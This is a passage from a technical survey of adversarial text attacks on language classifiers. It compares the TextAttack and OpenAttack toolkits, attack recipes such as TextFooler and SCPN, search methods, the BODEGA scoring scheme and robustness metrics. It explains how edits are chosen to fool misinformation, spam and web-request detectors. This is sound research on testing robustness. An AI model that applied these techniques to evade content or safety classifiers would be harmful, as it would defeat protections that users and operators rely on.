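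The published results also had large gaps. Morris and colleagues later ran five well-known attacks on nine combinations of victim model and dataset, for a total of 45 success rates. They could find only 18 of these in the original papers, including one each for DeepWordBug and the genetic attack.

TextAttack and OpenAttack, both from 2020, put many attacks into one piece of software so that they can share code, data and victim models.

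### How TextAttack runs an attack

TextAttack's *Attack API Reference* describes how the software connects the four parts of an attack. A typical round goes like this:

1. The search method picks a text to edit. At the start, this is the original.
2. Some constraints apply before any edit exists. They rule out words that the attack may not touch, such as very common words or words it has already changed.
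3. The transformation generates candidates by editing the remaining words.
4. The other constraints check each candidate, and the software discards those that fail.
5. The goal function runs the victim model on the surviving candidates, scores the outputs and checks whether any of them counts as a success.
6. The search method uses the scores to decide which text to edit next, or stops.

The victim model doesn't process the candidates discarded in step 4, so strict constraints save queries in each round. But the checks take computation too, especially if they use a sentence encoder. The transformation doesn't depend on the goal or constraints, so researchers can reuse it unchanged in another attack.

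A constraint can compare each candidate with either the original text or the latest edited version, and TextAttack has a setting for this choice. The TextFooler paper is inconsistent about which to use, and Morris and colleagues' recipe uses the latest version.

TextAttack also caches the victim model's outputs and the results of constraint checks, because some searches try the same text repeatedly. When Morris and colleagues attacked a BERT sentiment classifier, the genetic attack averaged 1,029 queries per text, and the cache supplied the results for 736 of them. SememePSO averaged 3,745 queries, with 3,080 results from the cache. Caching alone made the genetic attack five times as fast. A real attacker could also cache outputs, so the query totals overstate how many calls to the model these attacks need.

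Older code often discarded the original text after splitting it into tokens, then edited the tokens. This caused capitalization errors and could replace part of a word with a whole word, turning "aren't" into "aren'too". TextAttack keeps the original text alongside the tokens, so it can restore the capitals and punctuation after each edit.

The toolkit accesses the victim model through a wrapper, a small piece of code that takes a list of texts and returns the model's predictions. Morris and colleagues first tried to make the software detect what kind of input each model needed, but they kept finding exceptions. With wrappers, an attack can run on models from any programming framework, and one goal function works for every model with the same type of output.

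### Eight recipes and the parts they share

The table shows eight recipes with the settings Morris and colleagues published in 2020. "Ranked greedy" means greedy search with word importance ranking. All eight also leave very common words unchanged and edit each word at most once.

| Recipe | Goal function | Transformation | Other constraints | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Any wrong label | Counter-fitted neighbours | Word vectors, part of speech, sentence encoder | Ranked greedy |
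| BAE | Any wrong label | Masked language model | Part of speech, sentence encoder | Ranked greedy |
| BERT-Attack | Any wrong label | Masked language model | Sentence encoder, at most 40% of words | Ranked greedy |
| PWWS | Any wrong label | WordNet synonyms | None | Ranked greedy |
| DeepWordBug | Any wrong label | Character edits | At most 30 character edits | Ranked greedy |
| Genetic attack | Any wrong label | Counter-fitted neighbours | Word vectors, language model, at most 20% of words | Genetic algorithm |
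| HotFlip (words) | Any wrong label | Gradient-based swaps | Word vectors, part of speech, at most two words | Beam search |
| Morpheus | Lowest BLEU score | Changes of inflection | None | Plain greedy |

Five of these recipes use ranked greedy search, as do half of the 16 recipes in the 2020 paper. TextFooler and the genetic attack draw substitute words from the same source but differ in their constraints and search methods. Many attacks presented as complete methods therefore add only one or two new parts. Shared code also lets researchers change one part and hold the rest fixed, as Morris and colleagues did when they tightened TextFooler's constraints to make TFAdjusted.

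Two recipes can use the same part with very different settings. BAE requires a sentence-encoder similarity of about 0.94, measured over a 15-word window. BERT-Attack requires only 0.2, measured over the whole text, which probably rules out very little. Partly because of such differences, TextAttack's developers advise against comparing unmodified recipes.

### Giving TextFooler a translation goal

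Changing one part of a recipe can create a new attack. Morris and colleagues suggest keeping TextFooler's substitutes, constraints and search but replacing its goal with one for translation, such as changing every word of the output. The translations and scoring rule in this example are invented.

TextFooler's search needs a score for each candidate sentence. A translation model returns a sentence instead of label probabilities, so a goal function for translation could use the share of words from the original translation that are missing from the candidate's translation. The attack succeeds when the score reaches 100%.

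Suppose the model translates "The lawyer bought a cheap car" as "Der Anwalt kaufte ein billiges Auto". TextFooler first ranks the words by deleting each one in turn. Without "cheap", the model outputs "Der Anwalt kaufte ein Auto", which lacks one of the six original German words and scores 17%. Without "car", it outputs "Der Anwalt kaufte einen billigen", which lacks three of them and scores 50%, so "car" ranks above "cheap".

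The search then tries substitutes that pass TextFooler's usual checks. Replacing "car" with "vehicle" and "cheap" with "inexpensive" produces the translation "Der Anwalt kaufte ein preiswertes Fahrzeug". This translation lacks "billiges" and "Auto", so the score is 33%.

The new attack runs without any other changes, but it doesn't work well. The score rose even though the new translation is correct, because the goal function measures how much the translation changes, not whether it is wrong. The attack will also rarely reach 100%, because TextFooler never edits "the" or "a", so "Der" and "ein" will usually stay in the translation.

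TextAttack already includes a similar attack called Seq2Sick, which aims to change every word and uses counter-fitted neighbours and ranked greedy search. Unlike the TextFooler version, it ranks words by masking them, and its main constraint is a limit on edit distance. According to TextAttack's documentation, this recipe does not use gradients, although the original Seq2Sick depends on them. The recipe's results are therefore weak evidence of how well the original method works.

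Users also have to supply the translation that each recipe compares with the model's new output. Seq2Sick uses the model's own translation of the unedited sentence, while Morpheus uses a human reference. The documentation's example for Morpheus raises the limit on output length, because the default of 20 tokens would cut off many translations and distort their BLEU scores.

### Did the rebuilt attacks match the originals?

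Morris and colleagues compared TextAttack's versions of five attacks with the published results. Each cell below gives the published success rate, then TextAttack's, in percent. A dash means they found no published figure. MR and SST-2 contain short film reviews, IMDB contains long film reviews, AG contains news stories, and SNLI contains sentence pairs labelled for entailment.

| Victim and dataset | Genetic | BAE | DeepWordBug | SememePSO | TextFooler |
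|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, MR | – | 70.2 → 74.4 | – | – | 96.2 → 97.4 |
| LSTM, SST-2 | – | – | – | 93.8 → 96.5 | – |
| LSTM, IMDB | 97.0 → 73.0 | 73.2 → 88.8 | – | 100 → 100 | 99.7 → 100 |
| LSTM, AG | – | – | 72.5 → 83.4 | – | 95.8 → 95.3 |
| BERT, MR | – | 48.3 → 61.5 | – | – | 86.7 → 88.7 |
| BERT, SST-2 | – | – | – | 91.2 → 91.3 | – |
| BERT, IMDB | – | 45.9 → 55.6 | – | 98.7 → 100 | 85.0 → 100 |
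| BERT, SNLI | – | – | – | 78.9 → 91.8 | 95.5 → 96.3 |
| BERT, AG | – | – | – | – | 86.7 → 79.5 |

Nine of the 18 pairs agree to within three percentage points, all of them from SememePSO and TextFooler. The other nine differ by 4 to 24 points.

Morris and colleagues explain some of the differences. They tested a faster version of the genetic attack, with stricter language checks, so they expected it to succeed less often. Their version of SememePSO combines three lists of HowNet synonyms that the original used separately for different datasets, so it has more substitutes to choose from.

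Their explanation for BAE is weaker. They expected TextAttack's LSTMs to be easier to fool with counter-fitted synonyms because those models used ordinary embeddings, while the original LSTMs used counter-fitted ones. But BAE gets its substitutes from a masked language model, and its success rate also rose by 10 to 13 points against BERT, which doesn't use either set of embeddings.

Morris and colleagues give no specific reason why their results for DeepWordBug and TextFooler differ from the original ones. The victim models may be responsible, since they used the toolkit's own trained models instead of the originals. They tested only 100 long film reviews because some attacks would have taken over four days on 1,000, but chance is very unlikely to explain a rise from 85% to 100%. Because the code and the models both changed, comparing the results can't prove whether the new code is correct.

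Two versions of the same attack can have matching success rates but differ on other measures. On SNLI, the original TextFooler and TextAttack's version both succeeded about 96% of the time, but the share of changed words was 18.5% in the original paper and 7.2% in TextAttack. The lower share may reflect a different way of counting rather than smaller edits, because TextAttack joins the two sentences of an entailment pair into one text and so may have divided the number of changed words by a larger total.

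Some recipes differ from their papers on purpose. The BERT-Attack recipe now tries 8 candidates per word instead of 48, to save time. The PWWS recipe lacks the original's name swaps, which require access to the full dataset and its labels. The BAE recipe only replaces words, although the original can also insert them.

Other differences were mistakes. TextAttack's *Releases* records a bug that made the masked-model transformation try the least probable words first, and another that made the software undercount queries. The developers fixed both in version 0.2.15. The 2020 recipe for BERT-Attack still used 48 candidates, so a study that says only that it ran "BERT-Attack in TextAttack" leaves out details that could affect its results.

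### OpenAttack's looser design

Zeng and colleagues built OpenAttack partly because they thought TextAttack's scheme was inherently unsuited to attacks that rewrite whole sentences. TextAttack had no such attacks at the time, while OpenAttack had three: SEA, SCPN and Zhao and colleagues' latent-space attack. OpenAttack also included universal triggers and VIPER, which TextAttack lacked.

OpenAttack doesn't require an attack to have four parts. Each attack can follow its own procedure and call on shared services when it needs them:

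- **Text processing** splits text into words, finds their dictionary forms and identifies names and grammatical structure.
- **Substitution** supplies synonyms, similar words and look-alike characters, as well as paraphrases from back-translation.
- **Victim access** provides gradients, probabilities or labels, depending on what the attack needs.
- **Metrics** measure similarity, fluency and grammar, either as constraints during the attack or as an evaluation afterwards.

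This makes it easier to add an unusual attack but harder to replace one part of an existing attack. If the search and the edits share the same code, a researcher has to separate them before testing which one is responsible for the result.

OpenAttack was also designed to support Chinese and to attack several texts in parallel. Its SememePSO attack took 102 seconds per text with one process and 52 with two. These advantages have since shrunk because TextAttack now has a parallel mode and recipes for Chinese, French and Spanish.

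### Writing SCPN as a recipe

SCPN is a good test of whether paraphrase attacks need a different framework. Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*. A parser first analyses the grammar of the original sentence as a tree. The attacker then chooses a template, which is the top two levels of a tree for the new sentence. For "She drove home", the template is a sentence made up of a noun phrase and a verb phrase. One network fills in the rest of the tree, and another writes a paraphrase with that structure.

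Iyyer and colleagues picked ten templates at random for each input from the 20 most common in their training data. Their attack fits the four parts without much trouble:

- **Goal function:** any wrong label.
- **Transformation:** write one paraphrase for each of the ten templates.
- **Constraints:** require an overlap in word sequences of at least 0.5 with the original, and a sentence similarity of at least 0.7.
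- **Search method:** query the victim model with every paraphrase that passes, and count a success if any of them changes its answer.

The constraints sometimes fail, as they do in word-level attacks. When people rated 100 filtered paraphrases, they marked the text as not a paraphrase in 18.3% of the ratings.

Writing out the search method also explains how SCPN, which Zeng and colleagues class as a blind attack, could average 11 queries per text in their test. That average fits one query for the original and one for each of ten paraphrases. The network writes the paraphrases without any information from the victim model, but the attacker needs the model's outputs to know which one worked. The 68% success rate therefore doesn't apply to an attacker who has to send a single paraphrase without testing it first.

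*Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (2024) shows that this detail can cause problems in practice. Its researchers found no instructions for choosing a template in SCPN's paper or code, so they made their own rule, which queries the victim model with each paraphrase and picks the one that best combines confusing the model with preserving the meaning. A paper that had to name its search method would have been less likely to omit these instructions.

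*SeqAttack* (Simoncini and Spanakis, 2021) extended TextAttack to a new task and ran OpenAttack's version of SCPN inside it. SeqAttack's version can paraphrase a paraphrase, so its search can have more than one step. TextAttack later added a back-translation transformation, which also rewrites whole sentences.

Zeng and colleagues therefore overstate the limits on what the scheme can express, but their objection holds better for reusing its parts. Word importance ranking is of little use to SCPN, because the attack doesn't choose individual words to edit. Constraints on part of speech or word vectors need pairs of old and new words, which a paraphrase may not have. A genetic algorithm can't just join the first half of one paraphrase to the second half of another, because their structures differ. SCPN can use TextAttack's goal functions and sentence encoders, but little else from the toolkit.

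### Attacks that fit the scheme less well

Universal triggers are harder to fit into TextAttack's definition than paraphrases, because the definition concerns one original text and one edited text, while a trigger search looks for a phrase that works on average over many texts. SEA also learns general rules from a collection of texts before it attacks a particular one. A recipe could apply a finished trigger or rule to each text, but the search that found it would happen outside the recipe.

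GBDA does not divide cleanly into these parts. Its fluency and similarity terms are penalties within the loss rather than separate constraints, and its transformation and search are hard to separate because the attack adjusts the probabilities of all possible tokens at once.

Label-only attacks that work back towards the original text reverse the usual roles by making similarity the goal and the wrong label a constraint. The four parts can still describe these attacks, but a search that relies on a useful score from the goal function would need rewriting.

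### Other toolkits and a dataset of attacks

Several other tools are narrower. TEAPOT, from Michel and colleagues, for example, implements their method of measuring how much an attack changes the meaning of the source and of the translation. It is mainly for evaluating attacks on translation and similar tasks, not for supplying a range of attacks.

SeqAttack covers named entity recognition, in which a model labels each token as part of a name (of a person, place or organization, for example) or as an ordinary word. Simoncini and Spanakis kept TextAttack's structure and wrote a new goal function:

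score = (sum of the scores of all tokens that belong to names) / (number of such tokens)

A token's score is 1 if the model labels it incorrectly, and otherwise 1 minus the probability of the correct label. Ordinary words score 0, so making the model find names that aren't there doesn't raise the score. Some constraints also change. For example, BERT-Attack cannot replace a name, since turning a place into a person would change the correct label.

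These rules greatly affect the results. DeepWordBug caused at least one error in 78% of texts when it could misspell names, but in 27% when it could edit only the other words, with the same limit of five character edits. SCPN caused at least one error in 18%.

Cao and colleagues list another toolkit, RobustQA (2023), which covers attacks on question answering. Like SeqAttack, it supports only English.

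Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) used TextAttack and OpenAttack to build *TCAB*, a dataset of 1,504,607 successful edits. They ran twelve attacks on BERT and two similar models, RoBERTa and XLNet, using text from three sentiment datasets and three datasets of abusive comments.

The dataset's main purpose is to help defenders recognize attacks. Asthana and colleagues reason that many attackers will use a public toolkit instead of writing their own code, so a defender may be able to identify the method from the text. Their baseline detector distinguished edited texts from unedited ones with 91.7% accuracy and identified the attack with 66.7% accuracy. They trained it on examples of the same twelve attacks, so these figures don't measure its accuracy on new ones.

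Toolkits make it easy to run attacks on a large scale, but people still have to check the results. Many of the edits in TCAB changed the text's correct label. One attack, for example, replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic" in "the acting is amateurish". People rated 5,581 of the edited texts, and the original label still fit about 81% of the abusive comments but only about half of the sentiment texts. A rating in the middle of the scale counted as a changed label, so some of the texts counted as changed had become unclear rather than reversed in meaning.

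### The toolkits in 2026

TextAttack, Morris and colleagues' toolkit, is still in development after a quiet period. In April 2025, the software index Ecosyste.ms showed no changes to TextAttack's code since July 2024. The latest version, 0.3.11, came out in August 2026, and the developers still describe it as "alpha".

The documentation now lists 24 attacks. Most have a fixed task and goal, but the bad-characters recipe lets the user choose from seven goals, including ones for classification, named entity recognition and translation. It makes edits that are hard or impossible to see, using look-alike letters, invisible characters and control characters that delete or reorder text on the screen. The translation and summarization recipes also accept models other than the toolkit's own.

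OpenAttack seems to be dormant. Ecosyste.ms dates its last code change to July 2023, and RepositoryStats' *thunlp / OpenAttack* showed no newer work in 2025, with 18 unresolved issues. Its attacks remain available, but users may have to fix incompatibilities with newer software themselves.

Neither toolkit was designed for current language models. TextAttack's 82 built-in models date from 2020. Its newer prompt tool can edit a prompt and send each version to a language model, including OpenAI's, but it only collects the responses and doesn't search for an edit that causes an error. A user can write a wrapper that asks a current model to classify texts and returns its answers, but if the service provides only a label, most recipes lose the probabilities they use to rank words and compare candidates.

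## Comparing attacks fairly

Toolkits make it easy to run a dozen attacks on one model and rank them by success rate, but the ranking is hard to interpret. The top attack may have the best search method, or it may just have more substitutes to choose from, looser constraints or more queries.

Loosening an attack's constraints nearly always makes it look better. An attack that drops its similarity check, for example, can still use every edited text it could use before, and many others.

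Researchers have often compared attacks whose constraints differ. Yoo and colleagues point out that the TextFooler paper compared TextFooler to Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack, although TextFooler filters edits with a sentence encoder and the genetic attack filters them with a language model. They consider a 2019 comparison more severe, because Zhang and colleagues claimed to beat the genetic attack with an attack that had no constraint to preserve meaning. The PWWS and SememePSO papers kept the search space the same in their comparisons but tested only a few other search methods.

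TextAttack's documentation therefore advises users not to compare attack recipes as they stand.

### Exchanging the search methods

TextFooler's published success rates were higher than the genetic attack's. Morris and colleagues tested whether TextFooler's search method was the reason. They ran both attacks' search methods against a BERT classifier of short film reviews, first under TextFooler's constraints and then under those of TFAdjusted, their stricter version of TextFooler.

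| Constraints | Search method | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | Greedy with ranking | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
| TextFooler's | Genetic | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
| TFAdjusted's | Greedy with ranking | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
| TFAdjusted's | Genetic | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

The genetic search did better under both sets of constraints, but it needed over 40 times as many queries. TextFooler's published lead therefore didn't come from its search. Morris and colleagues attribute the lead to more lenient constraints.

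Constraints also mattered far more than the search method. Tightening them lowered each method's success rate by more than 80 percentage points, while changing the search method changed it by at most 3.9 points. The exact gap between the search methods is less certain, because the same paper elsewhere gives TextFooler's success rate against BERT on these reviews as 86.6%. That unexplained difference of 4.5 points is larger than the genetic search's lead.

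### Ten search methods in three search spaces

Yoo and colleagues ran a much larger comparison using TextAttack. They built three search spaces:

- **Counter-fitted embeddings**, with a minimum similarity of 0.9 between the old and new words' vectors and a minimum BERTScore of 0.9 between the texts.
- **HowNet**, with the same minimum BERTScore but no limit on word vectors.
- **WordNet**, with a minimum sentence-encoder similarity of 0.9 and no limit on word vectors.

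In all three, a substitute had to have the same part of speech as the original word, and the attack could not edit very common words or change any word twice.

Within each space, they compared plain greedy search, beam search of width 4 and 8, a genetic algorithm, particle swarm optimization, and greedy search with five ways of ordering the words. They attacked BERT and an LSTM on Yelp reviews and short film reviews, and also attacked BERT on SNLI, a textual entailment dataset. With three search spaces, this gave 15 combinations of model, dataset and search space.

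These are the success rates against BERT on 1,000 Yelp reviews, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets:

| Search method | Counter-fitted | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word order | 29.9% (61) | 72.3% (279) | 53.9% (118) |
| Ranking by deletion | 33.7% (189) | 91.9% (364) | 54.3% (238) |
| PWWS ranking | 35.3% (259) | 95.1% (1,300) | 58.2% (395) |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% (5,098) | 89.3% (11,015) | 62.1% (8,257) |
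| Plain greedy | 39.5% (810) | 93.2% (3,668) | 63.2% (1,480) |
| Beam of 8 | 42.7% (5,546) | 95.6% (19,810) | 67.3% (9,674) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 96.6% (62,346) | 74.9% (28,971) |

Plain greedy search succeeded 39.5%, 93.2% or 63.2% of the time, depending only on the search space. The least successful search using HowNet, which edited words in random order, succeeded far more often than the most successful search using counter-fitted embeddings. The same was true of the other four pairs of victim model and dataset. A paper could therefore combine a poor new search method with a generous search space and still report a record success rate.

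Only the attacks using the counter-fitted space required a minimum similarity between the vectors of a word and its substitute. Because the constraints changed along with the source of substitutes, these results don't show that HowNet is a better source of synonyms. Yoo and colleagues assumed that substitutes from HowNet and WordNet would be close in meaning because people had compiled both databases, and they assessed the edited texts only with automatic measures. Some of the extra successes with HowNet may come from edits that changed a text's correct label.

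### What extra queries buy

Particle swarm optimization and beam search with a width of 8 had the highest success rates overall. Particle swarm's average lead was only 1.2 percentage points, and it needed 6.3 times as many queries, or 10.8 times as many if one extreme case is included. Most of the lead came from BERT on Yelp. Across the other 12 combinations, the lead averaged about 0.4 points.

Particle swarm also changed more words. On Yelp reviews that every search method had attacked successfully, using WordNet substitutes against BERT, it changed 9.7% of the words, compared with 4.5% for beam search. Yoo and colleagues found that texts with fewer changed words generally had higher similarity scores and a smaller rise in perplexity.

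The genetic algorithm looks worse here than it did in Morris and colleagues' experiment, mainly because it was compared with stronger search methods. It still beat ranking by deletion, the method TextFooler uses, in 14 of the 15 combinations. But it beat the wider beam search in only one, despite making more queries in 11.

Access to gradients didn't help much either. One of the five ways of ordering words ranked them by gradient, but ranking by deletion or masking did at least as well in 12 of the 15 combinations.

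Yoo and colleagues also measured the attacks' success rates under a range of query limits, up to 20,000 per text for Yelp and 3,000 for the two datasets of short texts. On both kinds of review, methods that start by ranking the words reached fairly high success rates within a few queries. Plain greedy and beam search overtook them as the limit rose, while the genetic algorithm and particle swarm lagged behind. Ranking worked less well on the short entailment texts.

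At the smallest query limits, random order beat ranking by deletion because ranking by deletion uses one query per word before making its first edit. Ranking by deletion did better at all higher limits. Researchers who tested these methods with different limits could therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions.

Yoo and colleagues recommend ranking the words first when time is short or the texts are long, and using beam search or particle swarm otherwise. For texts of a sentence or two, they prefer beam search. In their tests against BERT on short film reviews with counter-fitted substitutes, beam search and particle swarm both succeeded 21.8% of the time, but beam search needed 175 queries and particle swarm needed 2,413.

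### One attack, two toolkits

Even the same named attack can give very different results in different software. Morris and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues each tested their toolkit on a BERT classifier of short film reviews from the SST-2 dataset. These are the success rates for five attacks that both teams tested:

| Attack | TextAttack | OpenAttack |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 94.8% | 90% |
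| SememePSO | 91.3% | 82% |
| DeepWordBug | 81.3% | 46% |
| BAE | 66.6% | 77% |
| Genetic attack | 46.5% | 36% |

DeepWordBug scores about 15 points higher than BAE in TextAttack but 31 points lower in OpenAttack. Both teams used 1,000 texts, so chance can't explain a reversal this large.

Several differences between the tests may have contributed. Zeng and colleagues allowed each attack at most 500 queries per text. That limit probably lowered the scores of the genetic attack and SememePSO, which averaged far more queries in TextAttack. It can't explain DeepWordBug's low score, because that attack averaged only 22 queries in OpenAttack. Different limits on the number of edits are a more plausible cause, since TextAttack's recipe allows up to 30 character edits in a text.

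The TextAttack and OpenAttack versions of BAE have different search spaces, since only OpenAttack's can insert words. The reported share of changed words is 14.5% in TextAttack and 68% in OpenAttack. The higher figure probably reflects how OpenAttack counts changes, because its edits averaged only 5.4 characters. If the software compares the original and altered texts position by position, a single inserted word makes every later word count as changed.

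Each team also attacked its own trained BERT model, and two such models can have different weaknesses even if they are equally accurate. The published results don't show how much each of these differences mattered. To find out, someone would have to run both versions of an attack on the same model and texts, then match their settings one at a time.

### A single score for success and similarity

A researcher who fixes a minimum similarity has to decide how high it should be. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, argue that no single threshold can guarantee that the correct label survives, especially in a task as subtle as judging whether a news story is credible. Their benchmark, BODEGA, sets no threshold and makes similarity part of the score:

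BODEGA score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity

Confusion is 1 if the attack changes the victim model's answer and 0 if it doesn't. Semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a neural network originally designed to compare generated sentences with references. Character similarity is 1 minus the ratio of the edit distance to the length of the longer text. All three lie between 0 and 1, and an attack's overall score is the average over every text it tried to edit, including those where it failed.

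Suppose an attack changes the model's answer using a text with a semantic similarity of 0.70 and a character similarity of 0.95. The score for that text is 1 × 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665. If the answer had stayed the same, the score would be 0.

Because the terms are multiplied, an attack that does very badly on any of them gets a low score, whether it replaces the whole text or makes tiny edits that never work. But a higher success rate can make up for lower similarity. If character similarity stays the same, raising the success rate from 50% to 60% exactly offsets a drop in semantic similarity from 0.90 to 0.75.

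Very different attacks can therefore get the same score. Przybyła and colleagues tested eight attacks from OpenAttack on four tasks related to misinformation. These are some of their results for detecting heavily biased news articles, averaged over four victim models:

| Attack | BODEGA score | Changed answers | Semantic similarity | Character similarity | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 0.56 | 90% | 0.63 | 0.97 | 910 |
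| PWWS | 0.37 | 79% | 0.48 | 0.98 | 2,052 |
| BAE | 0.36 | 60% | 0.61 | 0.97 | 589 |
| DeepWordBug | 0.25 | 33% | 0.78 | 1.00 | 391 |
| SCPN | 0.00 | 82% | 0.09 | 0.02 | 12 |

PWWS and BAE have almost the same BODEGA score, but PWWS changed many more of the classifier's answers, while BAE kept the texts closer to the originals. BAE also needed less than a third as many queries. BODEGA records the number of queries but doesn't limit it or include it in the score. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024), which uses BODEGA to test a newer attack, notes that researchers can also interpret the three parts of the score separately.

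The character term favours small edits over good paraphrases. SCPN's score of zero looks justified here, since its output had almost nothing in common with the original articles. But an excellent paraphrase with a semantic similarity of 0.90 and a character similarity of 0.40 would score only 0.36. Changing one digit of a date would barely lower the character similarity, even if it made a true statement false.

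The benchmark also compares whole recipes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of where an attack gets its substitutes. Przybyła and colleagues conclude that attacks using language models do better than those using word vectors or WordNet, probably because they take context into account. But they ran the attacks with their default settings, apart from one change to BERT-Attack to save time, so the attacks also differed in other ways. BAE and BERT-Attack both get substitutes from BERT, yet they scored 0.14 and 0.46 on the propaganda detection task.

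To check the scores, Przybyła and colleagues examined the 20 best-scoring texts from BERT-Attack's attacks on an LSTM in each of the four tasks. In 14 of the 80 texts, the meaning had changed so much that the original label might no longer apply. Eight of these came from rumour detection and five from fact-checking. The lower-scoring texts may well be worse.

### When the winner changes the meaning

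A 2024 competition showed that automatic scores and human judgment can disagree badly. Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*, describe how six teams attacked three classifiers on five misinformation tasks. The organizers ranked the teams by average BODEGA score over all 15 combinations of classifier and task.

The organizers then took 100 of each team's successful edits from one of these combinations, the fact-checking task paired with a RoBERTa model trained on adversarial examples. Two people judged whether each edit preserved the meaning, and a third settled disagreements. The organizers chose fact-checking because even a small edit can change the correct answer, which made it an especially hard test for the automatic score.

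The last column below estimates how often each team's attack changed the model's answer without changing the meaning. It is the team's success rate on that combination multiplied by the share of its successful edits that preserved the meaning.

| Team | Average BODEGA score, all tasks | BODEGA score, fact-checking | Success rate, fact-checking | Meaning preserved | Success with meaning preserved |
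|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | 0.75 | 0.80 | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | 0.71 | 0.82 | 100% | 7% | 7% |
| TurQUaz | 0.49 | 0.71 | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | 0.48 | 0.66 | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | 0.38 | 0.51 | 68% | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI | 0.35 | 0.44 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

The two teams with the highest scores, OpenFact and TextTrojaners, preserved the meaning least often. They swapped, added or removed words, while SINAI only replaced letters with look-alikes.

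The human ranking is also incomplete because it covered only successful edits. It put SINAI first, even though SINAI's attack failed half the time. On the combined measure, MMU_NLP and TurQUaz rank highest, and the gap between them is too small to matter given the sample size.

*OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues, 2024) describes the winning entry and examines its mistakes. About half of the edits examined added false information, as when "Teck was a professional athlete" became "Teck was a professional maid." Another quarter reversed the original statement, as when "Grease did not have a soundtrack" became "Grease did include a soundtrack." Only about 15% fully preserved the meaning.

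The team's edits had received average BLEURT similarities between 0.68 and 0.86. One cause may be that BODEGA scores different parts of a text separately and averages the results. In fact-checking, those parts are the claim and the evidence. If an attack leaves the evidence unchanged, with a similarity of 1, but alters the claim enough to lower its similarity to 0.64, the average is still 0.82.

Early experiments by Lewoniewski and colleagues also show that a composite score can rise when an attack's constraints are loosened. They modified BERT-Attack to accept less likely substitutes and doubled the number it could try for each word from 36 to 72. The BODEGA score rose in 14 of 15 combinations and stayed the same in the other. Average semantic similarity never fell by more than 0.01, although the team acknowledges that the added substitutes were less closely related to the original words.

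The leaderboard didn't account for the number of queries either. TextTrojaners averaged 15,458 queries per text when attacking the RoBERTa rumour detector, compared with 952 for ordinary BERT-Attack. Against the LSTM propaganda detector, TextTrojaners scored 0.70 with 593 queries, while TurQUaz scored 0.68 with 96.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

These results suggest a short procedure for anyone who wants to compare attacks:

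1. Decide which part of the attack to test, and keep the others fixed. A new search method should use the same substitutes and constraints as the older methods, including the search space for which their authors designed them.
2. Use the same trained victim model and the same texts, and give the attacks the same access to the model.
3. Check the final texts against the originals with the same constraints, even if the search has already checked each edit.
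4. Give every attack the same query limit, count the queries it uses to rank words, and report success at several limits.
5. Have people judge a sample of successful texts from every attack, without telling them which attack produced each one. Report how often each attack succeeds with the correct answer unchanged.
6. Report success, similarity, the size of the edits and queries separately, along with the software version and all settings.

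Recent papers follow this procedure to different degrees. The 2026 paper on the genetic attack GAversary does not follow the first step, because it changed the substitutes and constraints along with the search.

Guo, Zhong and colleagues did better with LBA, their label-only attack from July 2026. They compared it with other label-only attacks under equal query limits at several levels, as the fourth step requires. Because these attacks share a random start, the comparison is also a good test of the later search. The comparison with TextFooler fails the first two steps because the two attacks have different constraints and different access to the model.

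*PivotAttack* (2026) introduces another label-only attack and compares it with older ones under a limited budget and across a range of budgets, as the fourth step requires. The tests cover sentiment, topics and entailment, and the victim models range from small older networks to the language models Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 3. With equal budgets, an attack can still do better either because it searches better or because it has more edits to choose from, so the comparison isolates the search only if the attacks also share their substitutes and constraints.

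The same problems arise in papers that use attacks to test a defence. *WADBERT* (2026) runs five attacks on a detector of malicious web requests. Four use only the model's outputs, while the fifth, a version of A2T, also uses gradients. According to the paper, this means its query count is not directly comparable with the others. Even among the other four, TextFooler needed more queries than BAE and CLARE on one dataset and fewer on the other.

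BERT-Attack's edited requests had average sentence-encoder similarities of 0.92 and 0.97 on the two datasets. *WADBERT* notes that these scores don't guarantee that an edited request is still valid or still carries out the original attack. A single wrong character can break a web request, so a fair test would also have to run the edited requests against a server.

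## What attack results say about a model's robustness

An attack's success rate measures how often one search succeeded against one model, but the model's robustness depends on every edit an attacker could make, including edits the search didn't cover.

### Worst-case accuracy, average accuracy and stability

In research on attacks, robustness usually means worst-case accuracy over a stated set of edits. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, define this as the share of test texts for which the model is correct on every permitted version. One error among millions of versions counts as a failure on that text.

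Two other measures often go by the same name. Suppose a spam filter receives 100 spam emails, each with 50 permitted edits. It catches every version of 60 emails. It catches another 30 when they are unedited but misses one edited version of each. It misses every version of the last 10.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unedited emails | 60 + 30 | 90% |
| Average accuracy under a random edit | 60 + 30 × 49/50 | 89.4% |
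| Worst-case accuracy | 60 | 60% |
| Stability of the decision | 60 + 10 | 70% |

Average accuracy is the right measure of robustness to everyday typos, because nobody chooses them for their effect. An attacker looks for the one edit in 50 that works, so average accuracy can greatly understate the risk. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* treats robustness and ordinary performance as separate measures of progress, because an attacker can often make even a model that outperforms people do no better than guessing.

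Stability leaves out the correct answer altogether. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, defines it as

R_class(h) = average over x of [1 − max over x′ of 1{h(x) ≠ h(x′)}]

where h(x) is the model's decision on the original text and x′ is any permitted edit of it. The bracket is 1 if no edit changes the decision and 0 if at least one does. A filter that lets every email through would get a perfect score.

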